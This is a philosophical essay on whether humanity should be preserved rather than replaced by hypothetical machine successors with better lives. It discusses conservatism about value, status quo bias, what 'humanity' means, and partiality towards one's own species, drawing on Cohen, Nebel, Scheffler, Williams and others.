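A subjectivist can't criticise people for favouring the status quo on the grounds that it isn't worth favouring, since on this theory no desire is irrational just because of its object. Subjectivists usually ask what people would want if they knew all the facts and reasoned clearly. This would change some preferences, such as those of a worker who is reluctant to leave a bad job because he knows little about other jobs. But in many experiments people know as much about the alternatives as about the current option, so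 more information would probably not remove the bias. The subjectivist could add that ideally rational people ignore which option is current, but that assumes that favouring the status quo is irrational, which is what the subjectivist has to show.

Subjectivists may also object that the bias is arbitrary. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined someone who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays, and who would accept hours of agony next Tuesday to avoid five minutes of slight pain on another day. This seems irrational, perhaps because the distinction between Tuesdays and other days is arbitrary. Nebel asks what "arbitrary" means here. If it means that nothing about Tuesdays gives us a reason to ignore pain on them, the subjectivist is appealing to an objective reason. If it means that "Tuesday" is an artificial category, the objection doesn't extend to status quo bias, because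 "what exists now" is no more artificial than "me", and it seems rational to prefer an outcome because it is better for me.

A third suggestion is that many existing arrangements had arbitrary origins. Suppose a genie offers to switch Britain to driving on the right, with no accidents and no costs. Many people would see no reason to prefer the left just because it is the current side. The rule's origin doesn't explain this. Even if the first legislators had a motive for choosing the left, such as a superstition, we would still have no reason to keep it. Nebel concludes that we lack any reason to value driving on the left for its own sake, and a subjectivist can't appeal to such reasons.

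This conclusion only partly helps people who want to preserve humanity. On a subjective theory, someone who simply wants machines to inherit the world is no more open to criticism than they are. We need an objective theory to show that one of these preferences is based on a reason and the other isn't.

### How conservatism passes the reversal test

Cohen's principle is an objective theory of this kind. Bostrom and Ord would challenge someone who opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence to explain why the present level is best. Nebel points out that a conservative can answer without claiming that the present level is best. Either change might damage something valuable that already exists, such as our present ways of life, which is a reason against each. The preference still counts as status quo bias on Nebel's neutral definition, but it isn't a mistake.

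Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the benefits of higher intelligence may outweigh the reason to preserve what we have. The argument is also easy to abuse, since almost anyone who opposes a change can claim that it threatens something precious. To pass the test honestly, an opponent should be able to say what the valuable thing is and how the change would destroy it.

Cohen denied that his view was status quo bias. He noted that Bostrom and Ord limit their discussion to beliefs about which consequences are better, while his principle concerns how we should treat valuable things. In a footnote published after Cohen's death, Pugh and colleagues reply that his principle looks suspiciously like the bias and that his arguments are "not wholly persuasive". They are more worried about particular value than about personal value. This seems right, because a shared history with a thing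 is a stronger reason for keeping it than the fact that it exists.

Nebel agrees that Cohen's principle supports status quo bias, but infers that the bias is sometimes rational. Nebel also thinks a principle about how to act can affect which outcome is better. Suppose I could save two drowning strangers by taking a lifebuoy from my mother, who would then drown. Fewer people would die if I took it, but the outcome may be worse overall because it includes the wrong of killing my mother. Similarly, an outcome may be better in one respect because people have preserved what they had reason to preserve.

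Nebel's suggestion is awkward for conservatives in the successor case. If preserving humanity makes the outcome better, the figure of 100 already includes that improvement. A conservative who accepts the figures of 100 and 120 but still refuses the successors must agree with Cohen that some reasons for keeping a thing don't depend on how good the outcome is.

### What the examples support

O'Brien argues in *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) that most of the examples used to motivate Cohen's principle don't favour it over theories that give existing things no special weight. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) describes one rival explanation, that a thing's historical significance can make it valuable for its own sake. Suppose *David*'s beauty is worth 100, *Eve*'s beauty would be worth 120, and *David*'s long history is worth another 30. Someone who wants as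 much value as possible will then keep *David*, because it is worth 130 in total and *Eve* would be worth only 120.

A variation by Pugh and colleagues suggests that history matters more than existence. Michelangelo has just carved *Eve* without harming *David*, and immediately thinks of an even better statue, which would require destroying *Eve*. The case for going ahead now seems much stronger. *Eve* exists just as much as *David* does, but nobody has had time to admire it. If history explains our attachment to *David*, the example doesn't help a conservative in the successor case, because the figure of 100 already includes the value of humanity's history.

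O'Brien does think that one example favours Cohen's principle. *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley 2024) describes this "mirrored histories" case, which compares two possible histories of a universe with no beginning or end. In the first, a valuable thing has always existed but ceases to exist at a certain moment. In the second, it comes into existence at that moment and lasts forever. It exists for an equally long time in both, but only the first history includes its destruction. If we think the second is better, the amount of value can't explain why.

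People might prefer that history because they want to live alongside the valuable thing. O'Brien therefore stipulates that the person choosing will live alongside it either way. The thing will either appear just before they become conscious or disappear just after they lose consciousness for good.

Quigley accepts that this case isolates the idea that existing things deserve preservation, but doubts that the idea explains much of our conservatism. Cohen thought every sane person is conservative to some degree, yet someone who sees no difference between the two histories doesn't seem insane. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to refuse successors worth 120, because our strong reactions to Job and *David* can be explained in other ways, and our reactions to the mirrored histories, which are harder to explain in other ways, are faint.

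### Three versions of conservatism

Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, separates three views that people often run together.

**Existential conservatism** is Cohen's view that we have reason to preserve any existing thing that is valuable for its own sake. He argued that we should care about valuable things and not only about the value in them. Nebel agrees, but denies that conservatism follows. Someone who treasures a dress because it belonged to Princess Diana might not mind losing it while acquiring another of her dresses, and that wouldn't show that they cared only about value in the abstract.

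Existential conservatism also seems to protect too much. A pleasant sensation is good for its own sake, but we have no reason to prolong it when we could have a better one, and we needn't preserve sandcastles forever. The view has trouble with restoration too. Nebel imagines that All Souls, an Oxford college Cohen wanted to preserve, becomes a Christian rock record label. If we could reverse the change at once, a conservative would surely want to. But if the label has any value for its own sake, existential conservatism gives us a reason to keep it and no reason to bring back the college.

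**Attitudinal conservatism**, which Nebel attributes to the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, derives the reason to favour existing things from our attitudes. Valuing something involves being attached to it and seeing ourselves as having reasons to look after it. We can be attached only to things we are acquainted with, and nobody is acquainted with a replacement that doesn't exist yet. This explains why existing things have an advantage, and may explain why we would want the old college back. Nebel objects that the view covers too few things. He doesn't value opera but thinks it would be wrong to let it disappear if saving it were easy. We also seem to have reason to preserve great works of art that nobody appreciates, and beautiful planets that nobody has seen.

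Nebel's own proposal is **object-affecting conservatism**. Some things, most obviously people, are worth caring about for their own sake, and we have reason to preserve them when and because this is good for them. Keeping a person alive can benefit them. But many philosophers think that existing can't be better for someone than never existing, because someone who never exists can't be worse off. If they are right, creating a replacement doesn't benefit the replacement. Nebel is inclined to extend the view to ecosystems, sculptures and friendships, which may also have a good of their own, but doesn't insist on it.

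The three versions have different implications for the successor case. Attitudinal conservatism gives people who value humanity a reason to preserve it, but perhaps gives no reason to those who don't. Object-affecting conservatism is relevant only if humanity has a good of its own, separate from the good of each human being, because everyone now alive lives equally long whichever future we choose.

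### Conservatism as attachment

Quigley thinks object-affecting conservatism doesn't solve the problem of restoration either. If the college's replacement is also worth caring about for its own sake, we have reason to preserve it, and the harm to the old college has already happened. The record label is a misleading example because it is presumably worth less than the college.

Quigley's alternative develops Scheffler's view. We become attached to things by spending time with them and paying attention to them, and losing them is painful. Attachment fades gradually after the thing is gone, which is why people may want a recently demolished building back even if the new one is as good, but may no longer want it back much later. We can also become attached to things of little value, such as Cohen's eraser, and occasionally to things that have never existed. Someone who has spent years designing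 a dream house has a reason to prefer it to a slightly better house designed by someone else.

But if attachments get in the way of improvements, perhaps we should train ourselves to have fewer of them. Quigley replies with a third idea of Cohen's, that we must accept some things as given. People who are always ready to exchange their home or spouse for a better one are unlikely to be happy, because contentment partly depends on not comparing what we have with the alternatives.

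This is a plausible account of everyday conservatism, but it offers little support for refusing the successors. Quigley treats the pain of severed attachments as a harm to weigh against other considerations, and so sees no ultimate conflict between conservatism and maximising value. The figures of 100 and 120 already include that pain. The value of contentment is a good reason not to keep looking for a better humanity, but a weaker reason to refuse one we already know to be better.

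### A bonus of 30

Suppose that, under a conservative principle, an existing valuable thing gets a bonus of 30 whenever we consider replacing it. In the table, each new population would destroy or displace the one before it.

| What exists | Value with the bonus | Possible replacement | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity (100) | 130 | Successors (120) | Keep humanity |
| Successors (120) | 150 | Humanity (100) | Keep the successors |
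| Successors (120) | 150 | Better successors (140) | Keep the successors |
| Better successors (140) | 170 | Best successors (160) | Keep the better successors |
| Humanity (100) | 130 | Best successors (160) | Replace humanity |

The conservative keeps whichever population exists. With this bonus, the conservative would keep existing successors even if the alternative were a new human future worth 140.

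The conservative also refuses every step of 20 but accepts a single leap of 60, although both routes lead from 100 to 160. Someone who cares about preserving existing things has a reason to treat the routes differently. Three steps would destroy three valuable populations, forfeiting a total of 90 in bonuses for a gain of 60, while the leap would destroy one, forfeiting 30 for the same gain. The result is still odd for a conservative, because the principle blocks modest replacements but permits a drastic one.

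A conservative might multiply the existing thing's value instead of adding to it. Quigley illustrates ordinary conservatism with a multiplier of 1.2, which would make the successor case a tie. A multiplier of 3, Quigley's example of indefensible conservatism, would favour humanity over any successors worth less than 300.

The size of the bonus matters even more outside the successor case. If the successors' future were worth thousands, as a total utilitarian might estimate, a moderate conservative would have to let them take over.

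### Preferences that depend on the starting point

The conservative in the table prefers humanity when humanity exists and the successors when they exist. These preferences are reference-dependent, since each is held from a different starting point. Holding both at once would be contradictory, but Pugh and colleagues see no inconsistency in preferring whichever exists. If Michelangelo did destroy *David* to make *Eve*, he would then have a reason not to destroy *Eve* for a third statue.

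Schick (1999), in *Status Quo Basing and the Logic of Value*, also asks whether it is irrational to value things as gains or losses from where we are now. According to Nebel, Schick thinks that what we value depends on how we see an outcome, so keeping a mug we own and acquiring the same mug can count as different outcomes. Nebel replies that this would excuse nearly every inconsistency caused by wording. A patient could accept surgery with a 90% survival rate, refuse it when the doctor describes it as having a 10% death rate, and claim to be judging two different operations. We need an objective theory of which differences matter, and conservatism provides one, because whether a choice would destroy an existing valuable thing doesn't depend on how the choice is worded.

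Economists sometimes argue that preferences are irrational by showing how to exploit them. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay for each exchange and end up back where they started. Nobody can exploit the conservative with the bonus of 30 in this way. They accept a replacement only if it is worth over 30 more than what they have, so they will never accept the original back. But they do miss improvements, since refusing all three steps leaves them at 100 when they could have reached 160. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether preserving things was worth the difference, which is the original question.

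The philosopher Dale Dorsey raises another objection with the example of Erin, who wants to be a great dancer, fails after years of trying, becomes a painter and adjusts her preferences until she would rather be a great painter. Dorsey thinks this doesn't make painting better for her, because what is better for someone can't depend on which outcome is more likely. Nebel replies that this principle is too strong, because it would also stop us from counting transition costs, such as those of switching to the metric system. Erin has some reason to remain a painter, though perhaps a weak one, because her life as a painter is now an existing good.

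The worst adaptive preferences are those of oppressed people who have come to accept their oppression. Nebel can criticise these preferences without condemning every preference that depends on the status quo, because oppression is bad and conservatism therefore gives nobody a reason to preserve it.

Nebel also suggests a more speculative defence, based on Larry Temkin's argument that one outcome might be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third. If Temkin is right, we may be unable to rank all our options on a single scale, and could compare each with the status quo instead. Nebel isn't sure that Temkin is right. Even if he is, the successor case has only two options, and the example already ranks them.

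### Bias written up as theory

The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* calls Cohen's principle a "direct theoretical embodiment of status quo bias". People have this bias, so we would expect them to find the principle intuitive even if it were false. The post argues that this explanation is more convincing than most debunking arguments because it predicts the very intuitions that conservatives rely on.

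A conservative can reply that the critic assumes the bias is irrational. If Cohen is right, some of the tendency that psychologists have measured is a response to real reasons. But the experiments give the critic some support, because people also stuck with inherited bonds, which Cohen's principle doesn't protect. The tendency is therefore broader than the principle, and it would probably make us reluctant to replace valuable things even if Cohen were wrong.

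Judgments about restoration provide some evidence that people don't simply favour whatever is current. Someone who did should side with the new All Souls as soon as it was in place, yet many people would want the old college back. This isn't conclusive, because we may still think of a recently lost thing as part of the normal state of affairs.

Pugh and colleagues propose a different test, based on the large rise in lifespan in rich countries over the past century. If existing features of human life deserved preservation, losing the shorter lifespan would have been slightly regrettable, but that loss doesn't seem to have counted at all against the measures that lengthened life. A conservative could reply that an early death had little in it worth preserving. Hindsight is also unreliable here, because existence bias would make us approve of the lifespan we have now.

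The blog post also presents conservatives with a dilemma about how long the badness of a replacement lasts. If it is a single loss of 1,000, parents should exchange their child for another who would be happier by 1,500, which most conservatives would find appalling. If it lasts for as long as the original would have existed, a long series of replacements, each slightly happier than the last, could make the world worse and worse, even if it ended in something like utopia. The bonus of 30 can produce a similar result. Ten replacements that each add 20 would raise the value of the future from 100 to 300, but subtracting the lost bonus for each population replaced brings the total to 0.

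One reply posted under the essay is that conservatives should be moderates, opposing replacement for marginal gains but accepting it for large ones. This works well for statues but less well for children. However, parents have special duties to their own children, so Cohen's principle needn't explain everything wrong with replacing them.

The best reply to the other half of the dilemma comes from a footnote by Pugh and colleagues. They suggest that Cohen's claim about particular value concerns how we should treat existing valuable things, not extra value that a thing gains by existing. On this reading, the bonus represents the strength of a reason at the time of choosing, and we shouldn't subtract it from the value of the future that results. People living after the ten steps could be glad that their future is worth 300 and still think that their predecessors had good reason to refuse each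 step. The drawback of this reply is that a conservative who always acts on good reasons may stay at 100 forever. Cohen accepted that conservatives give up some value to keep existing valuable things.

Even if the principle is true, Nebel warns that status quo bias may lead us to give it too much weight or to use it as a rationalisation. If humanity really deserves a bonus of only 10, for example, we should favour the successors, at 120 to humanity's 110. A critic can therefore accept Cohen's principle and still argue that people apply it too strongly.

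## Whether humanity is something to be conserved

A conservative about value wants to preserve particular valuable things. Michelangelo's *David* is a single piece of marble, so it is fairly clear what preserving it would involve, but "humanity" could mean at least three things: the people now alive, the biological species, or a continuing history of culture and shared projects. Whether a conservative has any reason to refuse the successors depends on which of these they want to keep.

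### People, species and culture

People alive today will live equally long whichever future we choose, so a conservative who cares only about them has no reason to object to humanity's replacement.

The species would be lost, but that may not be what people want to keep. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that takes away everyone's ability to reason. *Homo sapiens* would survive, but without complex language, art or science, and most people would probably feel that humanity had ended.

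Human culture might survive if successors replaced us, but the successor case doesn't specify whether they would take it over. They could be heirs who read our books, continue our science and remember us, or strangers who build their own culture and take no interest in ours. Either kind could have a future worth 120.

Finneron-Burns compares several definitions of humanity by asking whether it survives in different scenarios:

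| Scenario | Humanity as all human beings | Humanity as abilities, culture and flourishing | Humanity as human beings with those things |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe leaves a handful of survivors | Survives | Ends | Ends |
| A virus removes everyone's ability to reason | Survives | Ends | Ends |
| Everyone lives a wretched life | Survives | Ends | Ends |
| Conscious machines replace humans and continue their culture | Ends | Survives | Ends |

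Bostrom's definition, "Earth-originating intelligent life", is close to the second. Under it, even strangers would count as humanity if they were built here. Finneron-Burns prefers the third, and accepts that anyone whose definition includes human bodies must explain why they matter. Her suggested explanation is a form of partiality rather than conservatism, since it appeals to the kinship we feel with our own kind, even though it makes no difference to the cosmos who writes the symphonies.

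A definition of humanity can't settle what we should preserve. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen, 2023) describes a future with no human organisms but billions of minds running on computers, copied from human brains and still much like ours. Many of us would not regard this as ordinary extinction. Mogensen thinks that what counts as survival depends on why we care about it. If we want to conserve something valuable that already exists, we will look for beings whose minds and bodies resemble ours, and radically alien descendants won't qualify. If we want good values to govern the future, even very strange beings could qualify, provided we could endorse the changes that led to them.

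A conservative would naturally give the first answer, but it creates a problem for anyone who hopes that heirs could satisfy both sides. Shiller's successors live better lives than ours because their designers leave out the worst human traits. The more the designers leave out, the less the successors will resemble us, so the successors with the best futures may be the ones a conservative is least able to recognise as humanity.

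### Valuable for its own sake

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. One is to maximise the number of happy lives. The other, which Frick favours, is that humanity has final value (it is valuable for its own sake) and that sustaining it is the appropriate response. According to Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, Frick thinks humanity resembles wonders of nature and great works of art in this respect.

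The two reasons lead to different conclusions about how human lives should be spread over time. Suppose many trillions of happy people could either live all at once, after which humanity would die out, or be spread over millions of years. If only the number of happy lives matters, the two futures are equally good. Frick replies that we can cherish and protect a thing without wanting more of it, so we have reason to make humanity last but not to make it more numerous. This view fits the survey in which people preferred a small, long-lasting humanity to a large, brief one.

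Finneron-Burns objects that humanity is unlike a monument. The Great Sphinx of Giza can last without anyone building another, but humans die. Humanity is therefore more like a forest, which survives only if new trees keep replacing the old. The comparison shows why heirs are a hard case. If an oak wood dies and someone replants it with pines, there is still a forest, but people could reasonably disagree about whether it is the same one.

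Frick's account of what makes humanity special, which Finneron-Burns quotes, includes language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, science and a sense of history. Heirs could have all of these. That alone wouldn't satisfy a conservative, who wants to keep the original, but one of Frick's examples favours heirs. He imagines humans surviving as separate generations, each starting from scratch without knowing that earlier ones existed, and says that much of what we mean by humanity would be lost. If continuity of memory and culture is part of what we should sustain, heirs would preserve that part, unlike strangers. Frick doesn't define the survival of humanity, so we can't tell from his argument whether preserving that part is enough.

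Frick's view might offer a stronger defence of humanity than this. Knutzen's *Unfinished Business* (2023) lists him among the philosophers who think the goodness of possible lives gives us no reason to create them. If these philosophers are right, the good lives that successors would have give us no reason to build those successors, and even a weak reason to preserve humanity would prevail.

But most of humanity's 100 also comes from people who don't exist yet, so by the defence's own reasoning, their happiness gives us no reason to create them either. The successor case is also a choice between two future populations, so someone who sees no general reason to create happy people may still agree with Shiller that we should choose the population that will be better off.

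### Projects that outlast us

Another argument for preserving humanity starts from what we care about during our own lives. Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, asks us to imagine learning that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after our deaths. Most of us would be dismayed, and few would first weigh the good and bad consequences to decide whether to be sorry. Scheffler thinks this reveals a conservative element in valuing, because to value something is, almost by definition, to want it to last.

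Part of the dismay is about people we love dying early. To set this aside, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile and the last generation is growing old. Nobody has to die early, so the story is close to the successor case, except that nothing takes humanity's place. Most people sink into apathy, and the narrator, an Oxford don, struggles to enjoy books, music, food and wine.

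Scheffler finds this plausible and assumes that something like it would happen. He calls this assumption the afterlife conjecture, using "afterlife" to mean other people living on after we die. Without an afterlife in this sense, people would lose confidence in the value of much of what they do. A cancer researcher would be working towards a cure that hardly anyone could use, and a novelist would have no future readers. Yet nobody treats it as a crisis that everyone now alive will be dead fairly soon. Scheffler concludes that, in some respects, the existence of future people we will never know matters more to us than our own survival.

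Scheffler admits that the conjecture is speculative. One objection is that James's characters are suffering from disappointment, because they grew up expecting humanity to continue. Scheffler replies that people who had always known they were the last generation would probably lack confidence from the start. This reply is also a guess, but it matters for the successor case, in which the last humans might grow up knowing they would be the last.

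Successors could supply some of what James's characters lack. They couldn't give the cancer researcher patients unless they were prone to cancer, but heirs could give the novelist readers. Heirs could also carry on traditions, which Scheffler sees as a way of passing on our values to people who share them. He also thinks we want a personal connection to the future, so that it seems "more like a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers. Heirs who remembered us might provide that too. According to an essay on Scheffler from IEET, an institute concerned with emerging technologies, future generations must share some of our values, aspirations and needs, but probably don't have to live exactly as we do. If so, heirs could do much of what human descendants do for us, but successors who were strangers to us would leave us nearly as badly off as James's characters.

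In a later book, *Why worry about future generations?*, Scheffler (2018) distinguishes reasons of love, interest, valuation and reciprocity for caring about the future of humanity. Heirs may be enough if our reason is that we want our projects to have a point or the things we value to last. They may not be enough if our reason is that we love humanity, since people who love something don't usually want a substitute.

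These arguments are weaker in the successor case than they first seem, because the two figures already include any despair among the last humans. The remaining claim is that humanity's future matters to us in its own right, and not everyone shares the attachment behind it. Meijers and Wolters point out in *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?* that Scheffler's case for caring about future generations is not primarily moral, so a successionist could say that it doesn't apply to them.

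Knutzen's explanation of why extinction would be bad depends less on anyone's attachments. It develops Jonathan Bennett's remark that it would be a shame if humanity's story stopped soon, because some of its long-term endeavours aren't complete. Knutzen distinguishes perpetuation-value, the value of keeping something going, from progress-value, the value of bringing a worthwhile project closer to completion. Art may have no final goal, so we can only keep making it, but the final goal of science is a systematic understanding of nature, and extinction would leave that project unfinished.

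Knutzen compares science to a relay race lasting several lifetimes, in which the early runners share in the victory although they never see the finish. This raises the question of whether a machine could take the baton. Knutzen writes of future human beings carrying it, but also says it would be strangely narcissistic to care mainly about our own contribution. If what matters is that the project advances, heirs could finish it for us. Strangers who worked out physics from scratch would also understand nature, but they wouldn't be completing our project, and Knutzen is concerned with endeavours already under way.

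The need to finish our projects is therefore an unreliable argument for keeping humanity. If heirs would be better scientists than we are, the argument favours replacing us. As Knutzen accepts, it also no longer applies once every worthwhile project is complete.

### Adding a value to humanity's 100

Fanciullo groups Frick's view with other "additional value" views, on which humanity's survival is worth something beyond the welfare of the people in it. Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard, for example, hold that letting humanity end would wrong past people who made sacrifices for future generations. Fanciullo prefers the view that only welfare matters, and argues that any additional value will conflict with welfare.

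Fanciullo's cases compare human survival with extinction, but the argument can be extended to successors. To test the objection, suppose the figures of 100 and 120 now count only welfare, and an empty world would be worth 0. If humanity's survival has an additional value *V*, its future is worth 100 + *V*, and we should refuse the successors only if *V* is greater than 20.

But a fixed *V* also applies when human lives go badly. Suppose *V* is 30, and that in some future human suffering outweighs happiness by 25. That future is worth −25 + 30 = 5, so it would be better for humanity to go on suffering than to die out peacefully. Anyone who sets *V* high enough to keep humanity in the successor case must prefer some human futures with negative total welfare to an empty world. Many people would find that hard to accept.

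Defenders can reply that humanity has its additional value only when people's lives are good enough. Fanciullo uses a series of possible futures to challenge this reply. In the middle of the series, half of all future lives are barely worth living and half are barely not worth living, so total welfare is zero. Each step then makes one more life slightly bad. If the additional value disappears as soon as the total is negative, it makes a difference only when the total is exactly zero, and Fanciullo concludes that it must be tiny. If it disappears later in the series, any particular cutoff seems arbitrary.

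The first half of this dilemma fails once successors are an option, because a value that never changes the choice between humanity and an empty world can still change the choice between humanity and successors with more welfare. Suppose *V* is 30% of humanity's welfare when that welfare is positive, and zero otherwise. If humanity's welfare is 100, its future is worth 130, which is more than the successors' 120. *V* shrinks smoothly to zero as human lives get worse, so on this view a miserable humanity is never better than none.

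The charge of arbitrariness is harder to answer, because nothing seems to justify 30% rather than 10%, which would favour the successors. One response is to deny that the two futures can be compared so exactly. Fanciullo illustrates this "imprecise equality" with Einstein and Bach. Perhaps neither was the greater genius, but they weren't exactly equal either, since one more good paper wouldn't have made Einstein the greater. If humanity and the successors are imprecisely equal when the successors are worth 120, they may still be so at 125, and we could reasonably choose either. But successors worth much more would presumably be better, and we would again have no principled way to say where the change occurs.

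Fanciullo grants that this doesn't prove additional value views false, because there may be a correct weight that we can't discover. The problem is also common, since people care about both privacy and security without knowing how much of one to trade for the other, and few decide that only one can matter. The view that only welfare counts gives clear answers in these cases, but it could still be false.

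### How much better a successor would have to be

None of these philosophers says how much better the successors' future must be to justify replacing humanity. Frick thinks the reason to ensure humanity's survival would presumably be outweighed or cancelled if people's lives were not worth living, and Scheffler wants future generations to flourish, not merely to exist. Knutzen says that welfare considerations might almost always outweigh unfinished business, but leaves open how to weigh the two. These qualifications concern only how bad human lives would have to be before we let humanity end.

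People can at least check that their judgments are consistent, though this can't show that their beliefs are right. Someone who believes in a fixed *V*, but thinks a human future with a total welfare of −5 would be worse than an empty world, must think that *V* is less than 5. They should then accept any successors worth at least 105.

The answer also depends on what the successors would preserve. Suppose *V* is 30, with 20 coming from human culture and its unfinished projects and 10 from the existence of human beings. Strangers worth 120 would fall short of humanity's 130. Heirs worth 120 would carry on the culture and projects, which adds 20 and brings their future to 140, so we should let them replace us. A conservative with these values would refuse strangers worth less than 130 but accept heirs worth more than 110.

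## Partiality towards one's own kind

Unlike a conservative about value, someone partial to humans would choose them even if they didn't already exist. By Nebel's counterfactual test, this is good evidence that partiality isn't status quo bias.

The experiments with inherited portfolios and incumbent politicians therefore don't count against a partial person. The critic needs a new argument, that it is wrong to favour one's own group. The original argument relied on the claim that favouring what exists doesn't track value, but partial people needn't think their own side is more valuable. A father who rescues his daughter from a river instead of two strangers needn't believe that she is worth more than they are. Similarly, someone can agree that the successors' future would be better, at 120 to 100, and still choose humanity. The dispute is about whether belonging to a group gives its members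 reasons that outsiders don't have.

### Williams and the aliens

Bernard Williams, in *The Human Prejudice*, argues that being human can itself be a reason for other humans to favour someone. He thinks the universe has no point of view, so humans are neither important nor unimportant to it, but they are more important to us. Critics object that "she's human" is no better as a reason than "he's white". Williams replies that when racists had to justify themselves, they rarely cited skin colour alone and made false claims about intelligence or character. By contrast, people who hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building try to rescue them without needing any theory of human superiority.

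Critics usually propose that a capacity such as rationality or self-awareness is what matters. Williams asks why. If critics answer that we value these capacities, we also value being human. If they answer that the world is simply better for containing them, they are relying on the universe's point of view again. This argument challenges the assumption that an impartial total must settle what humans should do, though the figure of 120 still has meaning, since we could reach it by human standards.

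Williams then imagines visitors from space. If they come to destroy us, the ethical question is easy: we defend ourselves. In a harder case, the aliens are benevolent and know much more than we do about running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence causes trouble, so they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate and others would resist, and Williams expects utilitarians to collaborate on principle. The aliens might even conclude that things will never improve in our part of the universe until they remove us. Principled collaborators might then have to agree, or suspect that their reluctance was one more prejudice. "Which side are you on?" is, for Williams, the only question left at that point.

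The aliens already exist, unlike the successors, so a preference for existing beings over possible ones can't explain why we would side with humans. A wish to leave things as they are could still explain it.

In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) defends Williams and quotes Peter Singer's answer, "I'm on the side that does what is right". Julian Savulescu suggests that self-interest could justify resisting the aliens even if morality didn't. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether resistance could be morally right. Self-interest would also give little reason to resist in the successor case, where everyone now alive can live out a full life.

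The story shows that loyalty to one's species is coherent, but not that it is good. Williams accepts that loyalty to a group can be accompanied by lies and violence. He also notes that many people approve of it in subordinate groups and distrust it in dominant ones. Humans dominate other animals now but would be subordinate to the aliens, so people could find the same loyalty ugly on a factory farm and admirable under alien rule.

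Williams also argues against judging actions from the standpoint of an ideal observer who takes on everyone's suffering equally. He thinks anyone who felt all that suffering would want to destroy the planet. Singer and Savulescu reply that the observer should take on happiness too. Grau answers that no amount of joy would make the suffering bearable to a sane person. Grau may be right, but we can compare two futures without feeling everything in them, just as a doctor can decide which of two patients needs help more urgently without sharing their pain.

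### Species, race and Superman

Savulescu thinks the difference Williams finds between racism and the human prejudice is a historical accident. A racist could treat race as a basic reason, offer no excuses for doing so and be just as wrong. No other creature can ask humans to justify themselves, which may be the only reason they haven't had to. Williams admits that the difference doesn't prove that favouring humans isn't a prejudice, so his defence needs a further argument.

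Singer, in *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, argues that bias towards our own species resembles the biases behind racism and sexism. He thinks we should instead give like interests equal consideration, whoever has them. Shelly Kagan, who once found Singer's argument compelling, now doubts it. Jaquet, in *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, presents Kagan's objection as a dilemma about the word "like". If "like" means that two interests matter equally to the beings who have them, the principle seems to have exceptions. For example, if two prisoners are equally miserable, but one is innocent and the other is guilty of a horrible crime, many people think the innocent prisoner's suffering should count for more. If "like" instead means that two interests are the same in every morally relevant way, Singer has to assume that species is not morally relevant, which is what he set out to prove.

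Jaquet thinks the objection succeeds and adds another exception, that parents owe their own children more than they owe strangers. This leaves room for what Jaquet calls indexical speciesism, the view that humans have no higher moral status than other beings but owe each other special concern. Someone partial to humans in the successor case can hold this view and agree that a machine's happiness matters as much as a human's, just as a mother can agree that other people's children matter as much as hers.

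Jaquet rejects Singer's argument but thinks speciesism is wrong for another reason. Species is a merely biological property, like skin colour, and by itself implies nothing about a being's mind. Jaquet argues that such properties should not affect how much consideration we give someone's interests. This is a serious objection to favouring humans because of their DNA.

Savulescu imagines us discovering that half the people around us are made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't care much, and Savulescu infers that species doesn't matter to us. Grau instead infers that we would still regard these people as human, because the ordinary idea of a human being has little to do with DNA. Grau's reply is reasonable, but it makes partiality a less reliable defence against replacement, because if silicon neighbours can count as our own kind, machines that grew up among us might eventually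 count too.

Kagan suspects that most of us aren't speciesists. In *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, Crisp reports a lecture in which Kagan pointed out that nobody thinks Superman matters less for belonging to another species. Kagan concludes that we give special status to persons (roughly, rational and self-aware beings). A reader of Crisp's post objected that Superman looks and behaves almost exactly like us, so he is a poor test of our attitude to other species. The example also concerns how much an individual matters, not whose future we should choose, so someone could think that Superman matters as much as Lois Lane and still not want his species to replace hers.

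The comparison with race is strongest when partiality rests on ancestry alone. Williams compares the humans who resist the aliens to Basques defending their identity. Many of us would sympathise with Basques who want their language and customs to survive, and Basques can want this without thinking they are better than other people. We would have much less sympathy for someone who cared only about keeping Basque blood unmixed. Favouring humans only because of their ancestry likewise looks uncomfortably like racial loyalty. But if someone favours humans because they care about a way of life, heirs who adopted our culture could share it.

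Choosing humanity in the successor case still differs in an important way from ordinary racism, which denies existing people what they are owed. The successors do not exist yet, so keeping humanity takes nothing away from them. Once they existed, treating their suffering as less important would be much harder to defend.

### Relatives and strangers

Nina Panickssery offered a simpler defence of partiality in 2025. She concedes that a definition of value that required biological humans would be hard to justify. She objects to AI successionism because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits. She wouldn't kill or sterilise her family so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them. She doesn't expect other people to prefer her family to theirs, but she hopes that most of them share her wish for humanity to continue and will work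 together to protect it. She would accept very gradual change.

Killing or sterilising relatives is wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with partiality, so the example proves less than it seems to. A couple's choice between having their own child and using a donated embryo is closer to the successor case. Even if the donated embryo would probably become a happier person, many couples would prefer their own child, and few people would call this a prejudice. So partiality can apparently extend to people who don't exist yet. But the couple would probably love the other child too, once they had raised it. One of Panickssery's readers similarly suggested that we might create successors who inspire more love than humans do.

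Panickssery says that her preference is hardwired by biology. The same reader replied that people also have a hardwired urge to hurt their opponents, which they are right to resist. Another reader thought the comparison misleading, because we can keep some natural preferences without giving up anything else we care about. In the successor case, however, keeping humanity means giving up 20. Panickssery therefore needs the analogy with family to justify her preference, even if biology explains it.

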